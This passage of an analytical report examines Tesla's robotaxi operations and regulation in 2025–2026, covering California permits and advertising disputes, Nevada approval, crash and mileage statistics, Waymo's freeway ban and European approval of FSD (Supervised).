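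The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so the DMV did not require another change to that name.

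On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had also dropped Autosteer, its lane-steering feature, from new cars, effectively ending the Autopilot name, according to InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot*.

### The "Robotaxi" name

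The DMV's case was about advertising cars for sale and did not settle whether Tesla may call a chauffeured ride "Robotaxi". Waymo has asked the CPUC to bar companies from describing Level 2 services as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi", and Uber also wants rules against misleading descriptions.

Tesla mainly argued that the CPUC would exceed its authority over autonomous vehicles by regulating the name, and that California already has laws against misleading advertising, some of which the DMV enforces. It made this argument in the comments dated 13 February, which the CPUC stamped as filed on 17 February, the day the DMV announced that Tesla had corrected its advertising.

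The case supports Tesla up to a point, since the existing law did work. But the corrective action came almost five years after the first disputed advertisement. A specific rule about names would probably be quicker to enforce, because the CPUC would not have to prove each time that a word had misled people.

Tesla also told the CPUC that the separate permit systems already make the difference between the two kinds of service "sufficiently clear to consumers". That is hard to believe, since few passengers know which permit their taxi company holds. Even the CPUC, in a January 2026 question to companies, cited Tesla as an example of a car with a driver "offering an AV/driverless feature".

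Tesla's own disclosures are much clearer. Customers in California must accept its terms before they can book, and the company says it expressly tells them that the ride will use a Level 2 system. They also see someone in the driver's seat when the car arrives, so they are unlikely to be confused for long about who is driving. The name is more likely to confuse people who never take a ride, such as investors who hear a single total for "robotaxis" in Austin and the Bay Area.

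The CPUC has not yet settled the matter. Baker's September 2026 proposal contains no rules on Level 2 services or on what companies may call them, and it would leave the proceeding open.

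## Is regulation what keeps drivers in Tesla's California cars?

Elon Musk has told investors more than once that driverless Teslas would soon carry passengers in California, once the state approved. If regulation is the reason Tesla's Bay Area cars still have drivers, four things should be true:

- California's approval process is long.
- Tesla has asked for approval.
- The state is withholding it.
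- Without the rules, Tesla would already be running driverless cars there.

California's permit process is long, but by February 2026 Tesla had not applied for any permit that would let it remove the driver. It does not appear to have applied since, so the state has had no application to deny. Tesla almost certainly would not have gone driverless in California in 2025 under any rules, but with looser rules it might have done so by the fall of 2026.

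### What Musk has said about California

On an earnings call in October 2024, Musk said California had "quite a long regulatory approval process", according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). He still said, "I'd be shocked if we don't get approved next year," though he added that Tesla did not fully control the outcome. In January 2025 he again named California as a place where unsupervised Teslas might drive that year.

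In July 2025 Musk said Tesla was waiting for Bay Area approvals that might take a month or two. A day later, investingLive's *Tesla has not applied for required robotaxi permits in California* (2025) reported that regulators had confirmed Tesla had neither a driverless testing permit nor a deployment permit. It isn't clear which approvals Musk meant. Tesla already had its charter-party permit, and the service it opened that month had a driver in every car. On its earnings call that month, Tesla included California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida in its plans for rapid expansion, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026).

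By October 2025 Musk was giving a different reason for the slow expansion. Reuters reported that he told analysts Tesla was "paranoid about safety" and was entering new markets carefully. He said the company could probably "just let it loose in these cities" but did not want to take the risk.

Musk was more specific on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call (Tesla, 2026). When an analyst asked what would lead the company to expand its fleet faster, he talked about the "march of nines", an engineer's phrase for raising reliability from, say, 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond. He thought this was "the only thing really constraining our growth in robotaxi". Earlier in the call, he had warned that if Tesla injured even one person, "regulators will immediately clamp down on our activities".

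In 2024, Musk described Tesla as waiting for regulators. By 2026, he was more worried about how they would react to an accident. Investors had good reason to listen to both explanations. Tesla was worth about $1.5 trillion in February 2026, and Reuters noted that much of this value depended on the belief that it would soon run a vast robotaxi fleet. California is the country's largest car market.

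### How long the process is

Musk was right that California's process is long, certainly compared with Texas's. A company needs permission from two agencies and must go through several stages, and the DMV's reviews alone can take months.

However, his own forecast implied that it was manageable. To be approved in 2025, Tesla would have had to get through every stage within about 14 months of the October 2024 call. That would have been quick, and possible only if the company had started applying almost at once.

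The process has also become longer since he complained about it. In October 2024 California had no minimum test mileage. The California DMV (2025) proposed one in the draft rules it released the following April, took comments until 9 June, and adopted the 50,000-mile minimum a year later. A company that disliked the proposal therefore had about 12 months to apply for driverless testing under the older rules. It might have had to meet the new requirements eventually, but it could have started sooner. Tesla objected to the minimum in writing but did not apply before the DMV adopted it.

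### What Tesla has applied for

Tesla did apply for one permit in the fall of 2024, the charter-party permit that lets it run a chauffeured service. CBT News noted that it had not applied for the DMV and CPUC approvals it would need for driverless rides. In the summer of 2025 the DMV pointed out that Tesla's testing permit, by then about ten years old, did not cover commercial passenger service, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*.

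On 26 February 2026, Reuters published the most thorough check of Musk's claims. Drawing on DMV records and statements from a DMV spokesperson, Reuters found that Tesla had done nothing during 2025 to secure approval for a driverless service. Tesla held only the entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety driver, and the spokesperson said the company had not applied for any other.

Tesla had also barely used the permit it had. In 2025, for the sixth year in a row, it reported no autonomous test miles on California roads. Its total since 2016 was 562 miles, about 1% of what California now requires before driverless testing. Waymo reported more than 13 million miles while obtaining its permits.

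Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who has consulted for the California DMV, told Reuters that Tesla was implying "they are ready and regulators are not". In his view, "regulators are ready, and they are not". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

The permits California has given other companies support Smith's view of the regulators. His claim about Tesla is more of an inference. A company might decide not to apply because its cars aren't ready, because it dislikes the terms, or because it prefers to collect fares with a driver in the car.

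### What the mileage records leave out

The mileage figures appear to come from the annual reports that permit holders file with the DMV, which released the latest set six days before the Reuters article. Permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). "Zero miles in 2025" strictly refers to those 12 months.

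The reports cover only testing of systems at Level 3 or above on California's public roads. They leave out simulation, private test tracks and anything done in another state. They also leave out the data Tesla collects from cars with Level 2 systems, which is largely how it develops its software.

On its October 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had driven more than 1 million miles in the Bay Area with a driver and 250,000 miles in Austin, according to Statementdog's Chinese-language summary, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). None of those miles would appear in the DMV reports.

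A million miles is 20 times the minimum the DMV adopted the following spring. Tesla clearly had the cars and drivers to meet that minimum in California, and could have done so quickly if it had been testing a system it described as autonomous. Its zero autonomous test miles therefore show that it had not begun the one kind of testing that leads to a driverless permit, but they are a poor measure of how much the company learned on Bay Area roads.

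The DMV also warns that it does not design the reports for comparing companies. Comparisons of how often test drivers took over need care, because the companies test in different places and conditions. The warning matters less for a difference in reported mileage as large as 13 million miles versus 562.

### The permit lists of fall 2026

On lists dated 23 October and 5 November, the California DMV (2026) still named Tesla Robotaxi LLC only among the companies that may test with a safety driver.

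| DMV permit | Companies that hold it | Does Tesla? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 26 | Yes |
| Driverless testing | 6 | No |
| Deployment | 4 | No |

These lists include only permits the DMV has issued, so a pending application would not appear on them. The DMV spokesperson's statement ruled out a pending application as of February. The headline of Kothari's article about the driverless testing permit Nuro received in April described it as one Tesla "hasn't even applied for".

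There seems to be no public report of an application since then. The April rules require a company to drive 50,000 autonomous miles in California with a safety driver before it can apply. Tesla could have done this in a few weeks, but it tends to publicize its mileage milestones and does not appear to have announced this one.

### Whether the state is withholding approval

Tesla never applied to operate without drivers in California, so the state cannot have refused it permission. The DMV was approving other companies throughout this period, so Tesla could not have been deterred by seeing the state turn everyone else down.

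The six that may test without a driver include some far less famous than Tesla. Tensor Auto can test in San Jose at any hour, at up to 45 mph. AutoMo USA can do so in several San Francisco neighborhoods, at up to 35 mph. Reuters counted three companies with deployment permits in February, and by November the DMV listed four: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. (Mercedes-Benz's permit is for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 mph, which is not much use for a taxi.)

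California also approved the one application Tesla is known to have made, for a charter-party permit, which the CPUC granted in about four months. The CPUC has also accommodated Tesla on a minor matter. In February 2026 Tesla's representative uploaded comments a few seconds after the deadline and, the next week, asked for permission to file them late. The judge agreed 33 minutes after she emailed her request, according to the emails attached to Mason (2026), *Email Ruling Granting Request to Late File Reply Comments by Tesla, Incorporated*.

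Tesla did have one reason to expect more difficulty getting permits than its competitors. Until February 2026, it was in a legal dispute over the name "Autopilot" with the DMV, which has considerable discretion over permits. Tesla may have feared that officials who considered its advertising misleading would be skeptical of its safety claims. That could help explain why it did not apply in 2025, but the dispute ended more than nine months before December 2026.

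### Whether Tesla would already be driverless there

Texas is a rough test of what Tesla does when it doesn't need the state to approve its software. State law allowed the company to run its taxis without a monitor from the day the service opened in June 2025. Tesla took seven months to remove the first few monitors and, if the outside tracker is right, about 14 months to remove the rest.

Regulation cannot explain that delay, which fits Musk's October 2025 remarks about caution. At the time, he also expected to remove the safety monitors in parts of Austin by the end of the year and to be operating in eight to ten metropolitan areas, according to Statementdog. If Tesla was not yet willing to leave its cars unmonitored in Austin, where it could have done so at any time, California's rules were probably not the only thing stopping it in San Francisco.

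The July 2026 call supports the same conclusion. An analyst from Wells Fargo pointed out that Tesla's fleet still seemed to number in the dozens and asked what the roadblock was. Tesla's executives gave several answers:

- Ashok Elluswamy, the head of AI, said the company was spreading across cities to prove that its software worked generally.
- Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said it wanted to sort out operational problems while the fleet was small.
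- Musk said Tesla needed driving data from the new Cybercab, and was collecting it in cars fitted with steering wheels and pedals.
- Lars Moravy, a senior engineering executive, said the company was meeting different rules in each city and state.

Only Moravy blamed regulation, and his answer does not fit Texas very well, because Texas cities have almost no power over robotaxis. When another analyst asked him whether Tesla needed anything else from the federal government to expand the Cybercab fleet, he said, "The short answer is no." NHTSA began its audit of the Cybercab six weeks later.

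The driving Musk described, in a Cybercab with temporary controls and a person at the wheel, is close to what California asks for in its first stage. Tesla says it has to do this driving anyway, and if it did some of it in California under its existing permit, in autonomous mode, the miles could probably count toward the 50,000.

Since July, though, it has become much harder to argue that Tesla simply isn't ready. On its call that month, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities and two states. By the end of September, the total was about 2 million miles (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, though Waymo's still drove seven times as many nationwide (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

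Elluswamy said that each new city took relatively little effort. Tesla had already driven a million miles in the Bay Area and had an app, a fleet and paying customers there, so it would be an obvious next step. San Francisco may be harder to drive in than Austin, but if California had adopted Texas's rules in the summer of 2026, Tesla would probably have had at least a few cars running there without drivers by December. Regulation is therefore a more plausible explanation for the drivers now than when Musk first offered it.

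### Tesla's objections to the rules

Tesla has objected in writing to how both California agencies regulate robotaxis. In comments to the DMV in 2025, it questioned why companies should have to test on the state's own roads and drive a minimum number of miles. It also complained of "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and other system failures, according to Reuters.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, had used much the same language about the DMV's draft in October 2024, calling the expanded reporting and compliance requirements "impracticable and overly burdensome". But it agreed that the DMV should have access to all the data it needs to assess safety.

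Tesla's objection to in-state testing is reasonable. A company that has driven 2 million miles in Texas and Florida with nobody at the wheel can't count any of them in California, even though truck makers can count some of their miles from other states. The DMV could cite differences in local roads and driving habits to justify giving out-of-state miles less weight, but not to justify ignoring them.

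When an analyst asked about state rules on sensors in July 2026, Moravy told investors that the best regulations set companies a goal and let them work out how to reach it. He called developments in New Jersey "a little bit disheartening". California's mileage minimum is open to the same criticism, because it specifies how far a company must drive and not how well. The safety case is closer to what Moravy wants, because the company makes its own argument that the car is safe.

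In its October 2025 comments to the CPUC, Tesla argued that several of the agency's ideas for driverless service duplicated DMV rules, which already require training for remote operators and a communication link to each driverless car. It opposed minimum staffing levels and response times for remote staff. It also opposed a general definition of which changes to a passenger safety plan need approval, predicting that companies would apply for the broadest possible plan to avoid repeated reviews.

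The company warned in that document that restrictions on Level 2 systems in hired cars could push investment into other markets. It also said that making companies publish the details of their operational design domains could discourage them from entering California or staying there.

But much of the document suggests that Tesla plans to offer driverless rides in California. Tesla asked the CPUC to let pilot vehicles run on manufacturer's license plates, to drop inspections of pedals and mirrors that a car doesn't have, and to allow some minors to ride alone. It wanted companies in the pilot programs to be able to serve airports that agreed to it. It recommended the laws of 15 other states, including Nevada, as models for letting privately owned cars join a robotaxi network.

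Some of this may happen, since Baker's September 2026 proposal would grant the requests on inspections and airports.

In its February 2026 comments, Tesla (2026) wrote that it was "not opposed to reasonable regulations" on driver assistance in hired cars. It also said that it requires its remote operators to work in the United States, which goes beyond the DMV's requirements, and encouraged the CPUC to keep discussing the subject. Tesla evidently objects to particular rules rather than to regulation in general.

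### Whether the rules put Tesla off

Rules can keep a company out of a market even if no official refuses it anything, because a sensible company won't apply for a permit when the burden of getting it outweighs its value. Musk could therefore be right about regulation even though Tesla never applied. But the lack of an application doesn't prove him right, since by that reasoning any company that stayed away would count as a victim of the rules. Looking at what applying would require of Tesla can help test his claim.

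The driving would be cheap. At an average of 20 mph, 50,000 miles would take 2,500 hours. If the car and safety driver together cost $100 an hour, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be $250,000. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏, or about $250,000 every 12 minutes. The company would also lose fares from the test cars, but it would need only a few dozen of them for a few weeks.

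Disclosure could be a much greater burden. Tesla would have to report its test cars' failures to the DMV, and journalists would compare its figures with Waymo's even if the agency advised against it. Tesla tends to guard such information closely. It has an understandable interest in protecting trade secrets, but a company whose drivers often had to intervene would also want to keep the data private. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell which reason explains Tesla's reluctance.

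A permit would also give the DMV more power over Tesla's driverless operations. In November 2026 the agency barred Waymo from California's freeways after Waymo's cars entered work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A problem found in California could likewise disrupt Tesla's much larger business in Texas. Musk fears that a single injury could bring a clampdown, which suggests he takes this kind of risk seriously.

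The rules may well discourage Tesla, mainly because of what it would have to disclose and the regulatory powers it would have to accept. But 26 companies have obtained the first permit, including several far smaller than Tesla. Most of the 26 have less to lose, because they don't have a chauffeured service that already earns fares without these duties. Tesla does, and the appeal of that service may matter as much as the burden of the permits.

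In 2024, Musk told investors he would be shocked if Tesla did not get approval the following year, which implied that it had applied or was about to. That differs from saying that the rules had put Tesla off. If Tesla had decided that the process was not worth the trouble, investors were waiting for an approval it had not requested from California.

### What happened when Tesla applied in Nevada

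Nevada also requires robotaxi companies to get permission, and Tesla asked for it there. According to IT之家, the company received a testing permit from the state's motor vehicle department in September 2025 and built an operations center in the Las Vegas area. In its shareholder letter for the end of 2025, Tesla listed Las Vegas among the cities where it planned to launch in the first half of 2026.

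Tesla applied to the Nevada Transportation Authority on 5 June, less than four weeks before the end of that half, asking for up to 5,000 cars in the first 12 months. On 27 July the authority issued an interim order for ten, Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*. On 20 August, the day after that article appeared, the authority's commissioners voted unanimously to approve up to 5,000, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026).

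| | Interim order, 27 July | Approval, 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10 | Up to 5,000 in the first 12 months |
| Area | The Las Vegas Strip corridor | Clark County, which includes Las Vegas |
| Harry Reid International Airport | No pickups there or within a quarter mile | Only with the county aviation department's permission |

The interim order also barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and required "appropriate human supervision". Tesla had to mark every car "Robotaxi" and tell riders before each trip that the car was driverless.

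Tesla's approval took 11 weeks from application. The regulator first allowed a small fraction of the cars Tesla had requested, then all of them. Tesla's limit is five times the 1,000 cars allowed for Waymo and for Aviari, another applicant approved the same day. The difference may reflect only what each company requested, and it doesn't mean the regulator found Tesla's cars safer.

Tesla sought permission to carry passengers in Nevada, where officials could have refused, so it is hard to argue that the company avoids every state with that power. It also accepted some conditions similar to California's. It must report crashes, keep inspection and repair records, and get approval before changing its operating area or other limits on its service. Tesla applied for its Nevada passenger permit about nine months after getting a testing permit there, but it has held a testing permit in California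 for roughly a decade without applying for the next one.

The comparison also gives Musk's position some support. Nevada does not require a minimum number of test miles, and Tesla went there first. California's extra requirements may have discouraged the company, but it may also have preferred to start with a tourist city that has wide roads and little rain.

The Nevada vote also does not show how California would treat an application from Tesla. The two states ask for different evidence, and the California DMV would be examining a safety case that Nevada's transportation authority may never have seen. After the August approval, the Nevada authority's staff still had to verify that Tesla had met conditions on inspections, insurance, fares and access for disabled riders before the company could carry passengers. Tesla would then have 120 days from receiving the permit to start the service.

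## What test miles and crash records show about safety

California requires evidence before a company removes the driver, while Texas mostly deals with problems afterward. The test miles California requires are too few to show how often a car crashes, though they can expose common faults. Crash reports become more informative as a fleet drives more miles. But Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes until May 2026, and outsiders still have only rough mileage figures to compare with the number of crashes.

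### What 50,000 miles can show

If a company drives California's minimum of 50,000 autonomous miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its true crash rate is no higher than about one per 16,700 miles. This follows from the rule of three, which assumes that crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, or 3/50,000 in this case.

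The average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla safety reports cited by Fortune (2026). Software that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could therefore still crash nearly 14 times as often as a person. For major crashes, Tesla's figure for the average driver is one every 660,000 miles, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

| Miles without a crash | Highest rate still plausible | Comparison |
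|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 per 16,700 miles | California's minimum for one stage |
| 100,000 | 1 per 33,300 miles | California's minimum for both stages |
| 687,000 | 1 per 229,000 miles | Average driver, minor collisions |
| 2 million | 1 per 660,000 miles | Average driver, major crashes |
| 250 to 300 million, without a death | Just over 1 death per 100 million miles | Deaths on American roads |

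An average driver would get through 50,000 miles without a minor collision about 80% of the time. A driver who crashed four times as often would do so about 42% of the time, so a collision-free record over that distance hardly distinguishes the two. In the first stage of testing, the safety driver also prevents some crashes, so the result reflects both the person and the software.

The last row of the table agrees with an estimate by RAND, a research organization. According to a summary quoted by Sidley, driverless cars would have to cover "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions" to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. The higher figures are for showing small differences, such as software being slightly safer than a human driver.

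Of the companies discussed here, only Waymo has driven that kind of distance. It had passed 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Tesla's robotaxis averaged about 150,000 miles a day that fall, and at that rate they would need about five years to reach 275 million miles.

No regulator could sensibly require that many miles before launch, but the mileage rule has other uses. California's regulations define testing as driving to assess, demonstrate and validate what the system can do. By the rule of three, a fault that appears on average once every 16,700 miles has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 50,000 miles. One that appears every 5,000 miles should show up about ten times, which gives engineers a good chance to find and fix it. The test drivers and remote staff also get practice on the streets where the service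 will run.

Test miles are more informative when the regulator counts events that are more common than crashes, such as hard braking. In February 2026, the California DMV proposed defining hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) at roughly half the force of gravity or more. Even a small fleet might brake that hard often enough to show a pattern.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

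The main public record of crashes in Austin comes from the federal reports that companies must file with NHTSA. In January 2026, as Tesla removed its first monitors, Bloomberg News reported nine crashes in six months of 2025. By late 2026, the total for all of Tesla's robotaxis was 43.

| Crashes from mid-2025 to | Total | Cities | Monitor in the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, as reported in January | 9 | Austin | Yes |
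| January 2026 | 14 | Austin | Yes |
| March 2026 | 17 | Austin | Yes |
| September 2026 | 43 | All robotaxi cities | In 19 crashes |

The last row comes from Motorhead, the newsletter critical of Tesla. Motorhead does not give a separate total for Austin, and by July Tesla was also running unmonitored cars in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites Electrek's calculation that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 paid miles. That rate is four times Tesla's figure for how often an average driver has a minor collision. Electrek argued in March that the software alone would have done worse, since a monitor ready to stop the car presumably prevented some crashes.

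At that point, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell who had caused the crashes. Tesla had marked every description as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro gave detailed accounts of their crashes, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Five months after a July 2025 crash, Tesla had also amended its report to add that the crash had caused minor injuries and a hospitalization.

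In May 2026 Tesla released descriptions of all 17 crashes, and they were mostly favorable to the company. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, though it found a few of the crashes concerning. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to the electric-car site EVwire. In several cases the Tesla was stopped when a scooter, a bus or another vehicle hit it.

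In at least two of the 17 crashes, a remote employee was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that one employee sped up after a monitor asked for help, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence. In four of the five remotely driven crashes that Motorhead counted, the car had already stopped or could not continue on its own. A person was steering when these four cars crashed, but had to take over because the software could not carry on.

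Crashes without a monitor first appeared in the record in May 2026. Motorhead counted three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. That makes 24 in nearly 2 million unmonitored miles, or about one every 83,000 miles.

Based on Tesla's own mileage figures, crashes involving its unmonitored cars appear to have risen more slowly than mileage, though Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster. The unmonitored cars had nine crashes through July, and Tesla had reported 380,000 miles by 22 July, which gives one crash every 42,000 miles. The next 15 crashes came over roughly 1.6 million miles, or one every 108,000. The dates for crashes and mileage don't match exactly and the number of crashes is small, so part of the improvement may be luck.

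The service had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, too few to measure its crash rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000. The early rate with monitors, one per 57,000 miles, is just inside that range, so the record can't establish whether the service became safer or more dangerous when the monitors left.

In July, Tesla claimed zero "notable" incidents in its first 380,000 unmonitored miles. It had reported crashes by then, so the claim depends on what counts as notable. In both crashes it reported for the month to mid-July, another driver hit a stationary Tesla, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). Even if Tesla had no serious crash in those 380,000 miles, by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as one per 127,000 miles, about five times the average driver's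 rate of major crashes.

The Cybercab had eight reported crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved cars with a steering wheel and a person supervising. Most of the crashes happened at low speed, but an Austin crash at 5 mph led to a hospital visit. In another crash, a Cybercab and a passenger car collided at 53 mph, and the filing lists the injuries as unknown.

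Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner sent three video links. The agency's notice lists no crashes.

### Why the comparisons are uncertain

Robotaxi companies have to report incidents that most drivers would never report. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later said they had sought medical care. Federal data list this as a crash with a fixed object and a hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Crash statistics for human drivers leave out many such minor incidents, which makes Tesla's robotaxis look worse by comparison.

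The mileage figures have problems too. Electrek's estimate used paid miles, which leave out trips without a customer, but the crash count includes cars with no passengers, so the crash rate again looks too high. Tesla later reported about 2.4 million paid miles through June 2026, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026), but it isn't clear whether this includes the Bay Area, where a person drives. If it does, dividing the Texas crashes by that total could make the service look safer than it is.

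Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Drivers as a group do many of their miles on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while Tesla's early robotaxis worked in part of one city, so comparing the two is biased against the robotaxis. The bias favors Tesla when it compares FSD (Supervised) with the average driver. Tesla reports one major crash every 5.3 million miles with the system on, eight times the distance it gives for the average driver. According to Particle News, researchers dispute the comparison because customers use the system heavily on highways and because Tesla counts crashes differently.

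Waymo's national crash record is hard to compare fairly with Tesla's, even though Waymo also runs taxis in Austin and reports to the same agency. The record covers other cities and, until November, freeways, and Waymo's cars had no monitors to prevent crashes. A fair test would compare crashes of the same severity on similar streets, but Motorhead found only three injury crashes in Tesla's whole robotaxi record, far too few to calculate a reliable rate.

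Deaths are even rarer. The average rate for American drivers implies about 0.02 deaths in 2 million miles. Software with ten times that death rate would probably also have covered that distance without a death.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo, the most thoroughly tested operator in the state, from every California freeway. Popa describes the events that led to the order:

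- **November 2025:** Waymo opens freeway rides to the public.
- **May 2026:** Waymo's cars drive into freeway construction zones. The company stops freeway rides and files a software recall for 3,871 vehicles.
- **Late July:** Freeway rides resume.
- **5 November:** Three Waymo cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame.
- **6 November:** A Waymo car tries to pass Highway Patrol cars that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.
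- **11 November:** The DMV's order takes effect.
- **17 November:** The public learns of it.

The DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from California freeways five days after the second November incident. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety", the standard that lets it act without the usual notice. The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide.

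Waymo said the US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV was more concerned that the problem had come back. It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and the company's corrections evidently did not work well enough. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

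Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles while obtaining its California permits, so a shortage of miles did not cause the failure. Freeway closures are uncommon and vary in layout, and a car can drive many miles on city streets without encountering one. The permits did not prevent the failure, but they gave the DMV a quick way to respond before anyone was hurt.

Texas could probably have opened a case on the same facts, since driving into an active freeway work zone is arguably likely to cause serious bodily injury, even if the car hits nobody. But TxDMV could not have imposed an immediate ban, because Waymo would have kept its authorization during the time allowed to fix the problem.

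Waymo paused its freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Austin among the five. California's order had no force in Texas, but it seems to have prompted Waymo to take this precaution there.

If a regulator corrects a robotaxi company in Texas, it is likely to be NHTSA. On 6 May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all involving cars with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. On 20 August NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, whose software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride was to update them all by the end of August. The federal process worked and applied nationwide, but it began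 only after a long series of crashes and took 15 weeks to get from investigation to recall.

### What each state publishes

California collects much more information than Texas about companies with autonomous vehicle permits, and publishes a good deal of it. Texas provides better information on fleet size through its public register.

| | California, for autonomous vehicle permit holders | Texas |
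|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | Vehicle numbers in the CPUC's trip data | Public register of every authorized vehicle |
| Miles driven | Annual test totals, plus quarterly CPUC trip data | Not required |
| Failures during testing | Annual reports through 2025, now monthly filings | Not required |
| Crashes | Reports to the DMV and CPUC | No crash history in the application |
| Remote help | Data on cars that get stuck | Not required |

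California's record has gaps. The DMV's annual reports on takeovers by test drivers did not cover cars operating under deployment permits, so they left out much of Waymo's paid service. The new filings on miles and stuck cars continue after deployment, so they could fill part of that gap if the DMV publishes them in enough detail. The public also did not learn of the Waymo order for six days.

Anyone calculating a crash rate for Austin has to combine federal reports with whatever mileage Tesla chooses to announce. Texas could make the data much better by requiring each company to report its miles by city every month, separating those driven with a monitor from those driven without one. Neither state publishes a full count of how often remote staff advise or drive the cars.

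California's reporting system doesn't cover Tesla's Bay Area service because the cars use a Level 2 system. NHTSA receives reports of certain crashes involving such systems, but redactions continue to limit what the public can learn from them, as *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) noted in November. The public therefore has less information about crashes involving Tesla's chauffeured cars in San Francisco than about those involving its driverless cars in Austin.

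## Europe: approval of FSD (Supervised) as driver assistance

In Europe, Tesla has sought approval for FSD (Supervised), the Level 2 system it sells to customers. The person in the driver's seat remains responsible for driving, so this approval does not allow a Tesla taxi with nobody at the wheel. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, was the first to approve the system, on 10 April 2026. RDW wrote in its explanation of the decision that a car with FSD (Supervised) "is not self-driving".

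Legally, European Teslas using FSD (Supervised) are closer to Tesla's chauffeured cars in San Francisco than to its robotaxis in Austin. But California lets people drive with a Level 2 system without a DMV permit, whereas Tesla needed an authority's approval before it could turn on FSD (Supervised) for European customers. A driverless Tesla would come under separate European rules. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), thinks self-driving vehicles could reach Finnish roads as early as 2028.

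### How type approval works

Unlike American regulators, European authorities check vehicles before they go on sale. For a driver-assistance system, type approval has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority, describes the system's design and supplies a vehicle for testing.
2. The authority audits the documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads.
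3. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority issues an approval, which is normally valid throughout the EU.
4. The manufacturer monitors the system in use and reports to the authority.

RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year, for complete vehicles and for components, including driver-assistance systems.

To get FSD (Supervised) approved in the Netherlands, Tesla had to satisfy the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, even though the system has a driver to correct its mistakes. Texas only required Tesla to affirm six statements about its driverless cars.

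RDW also warns that Tesla's European and American software versions differ and cannot be compared one to one. Neither Tesla's favorable crash figures from the United States nor the American investigations of FSD therefore show how safely the European version drives.

### UN Regulation 171

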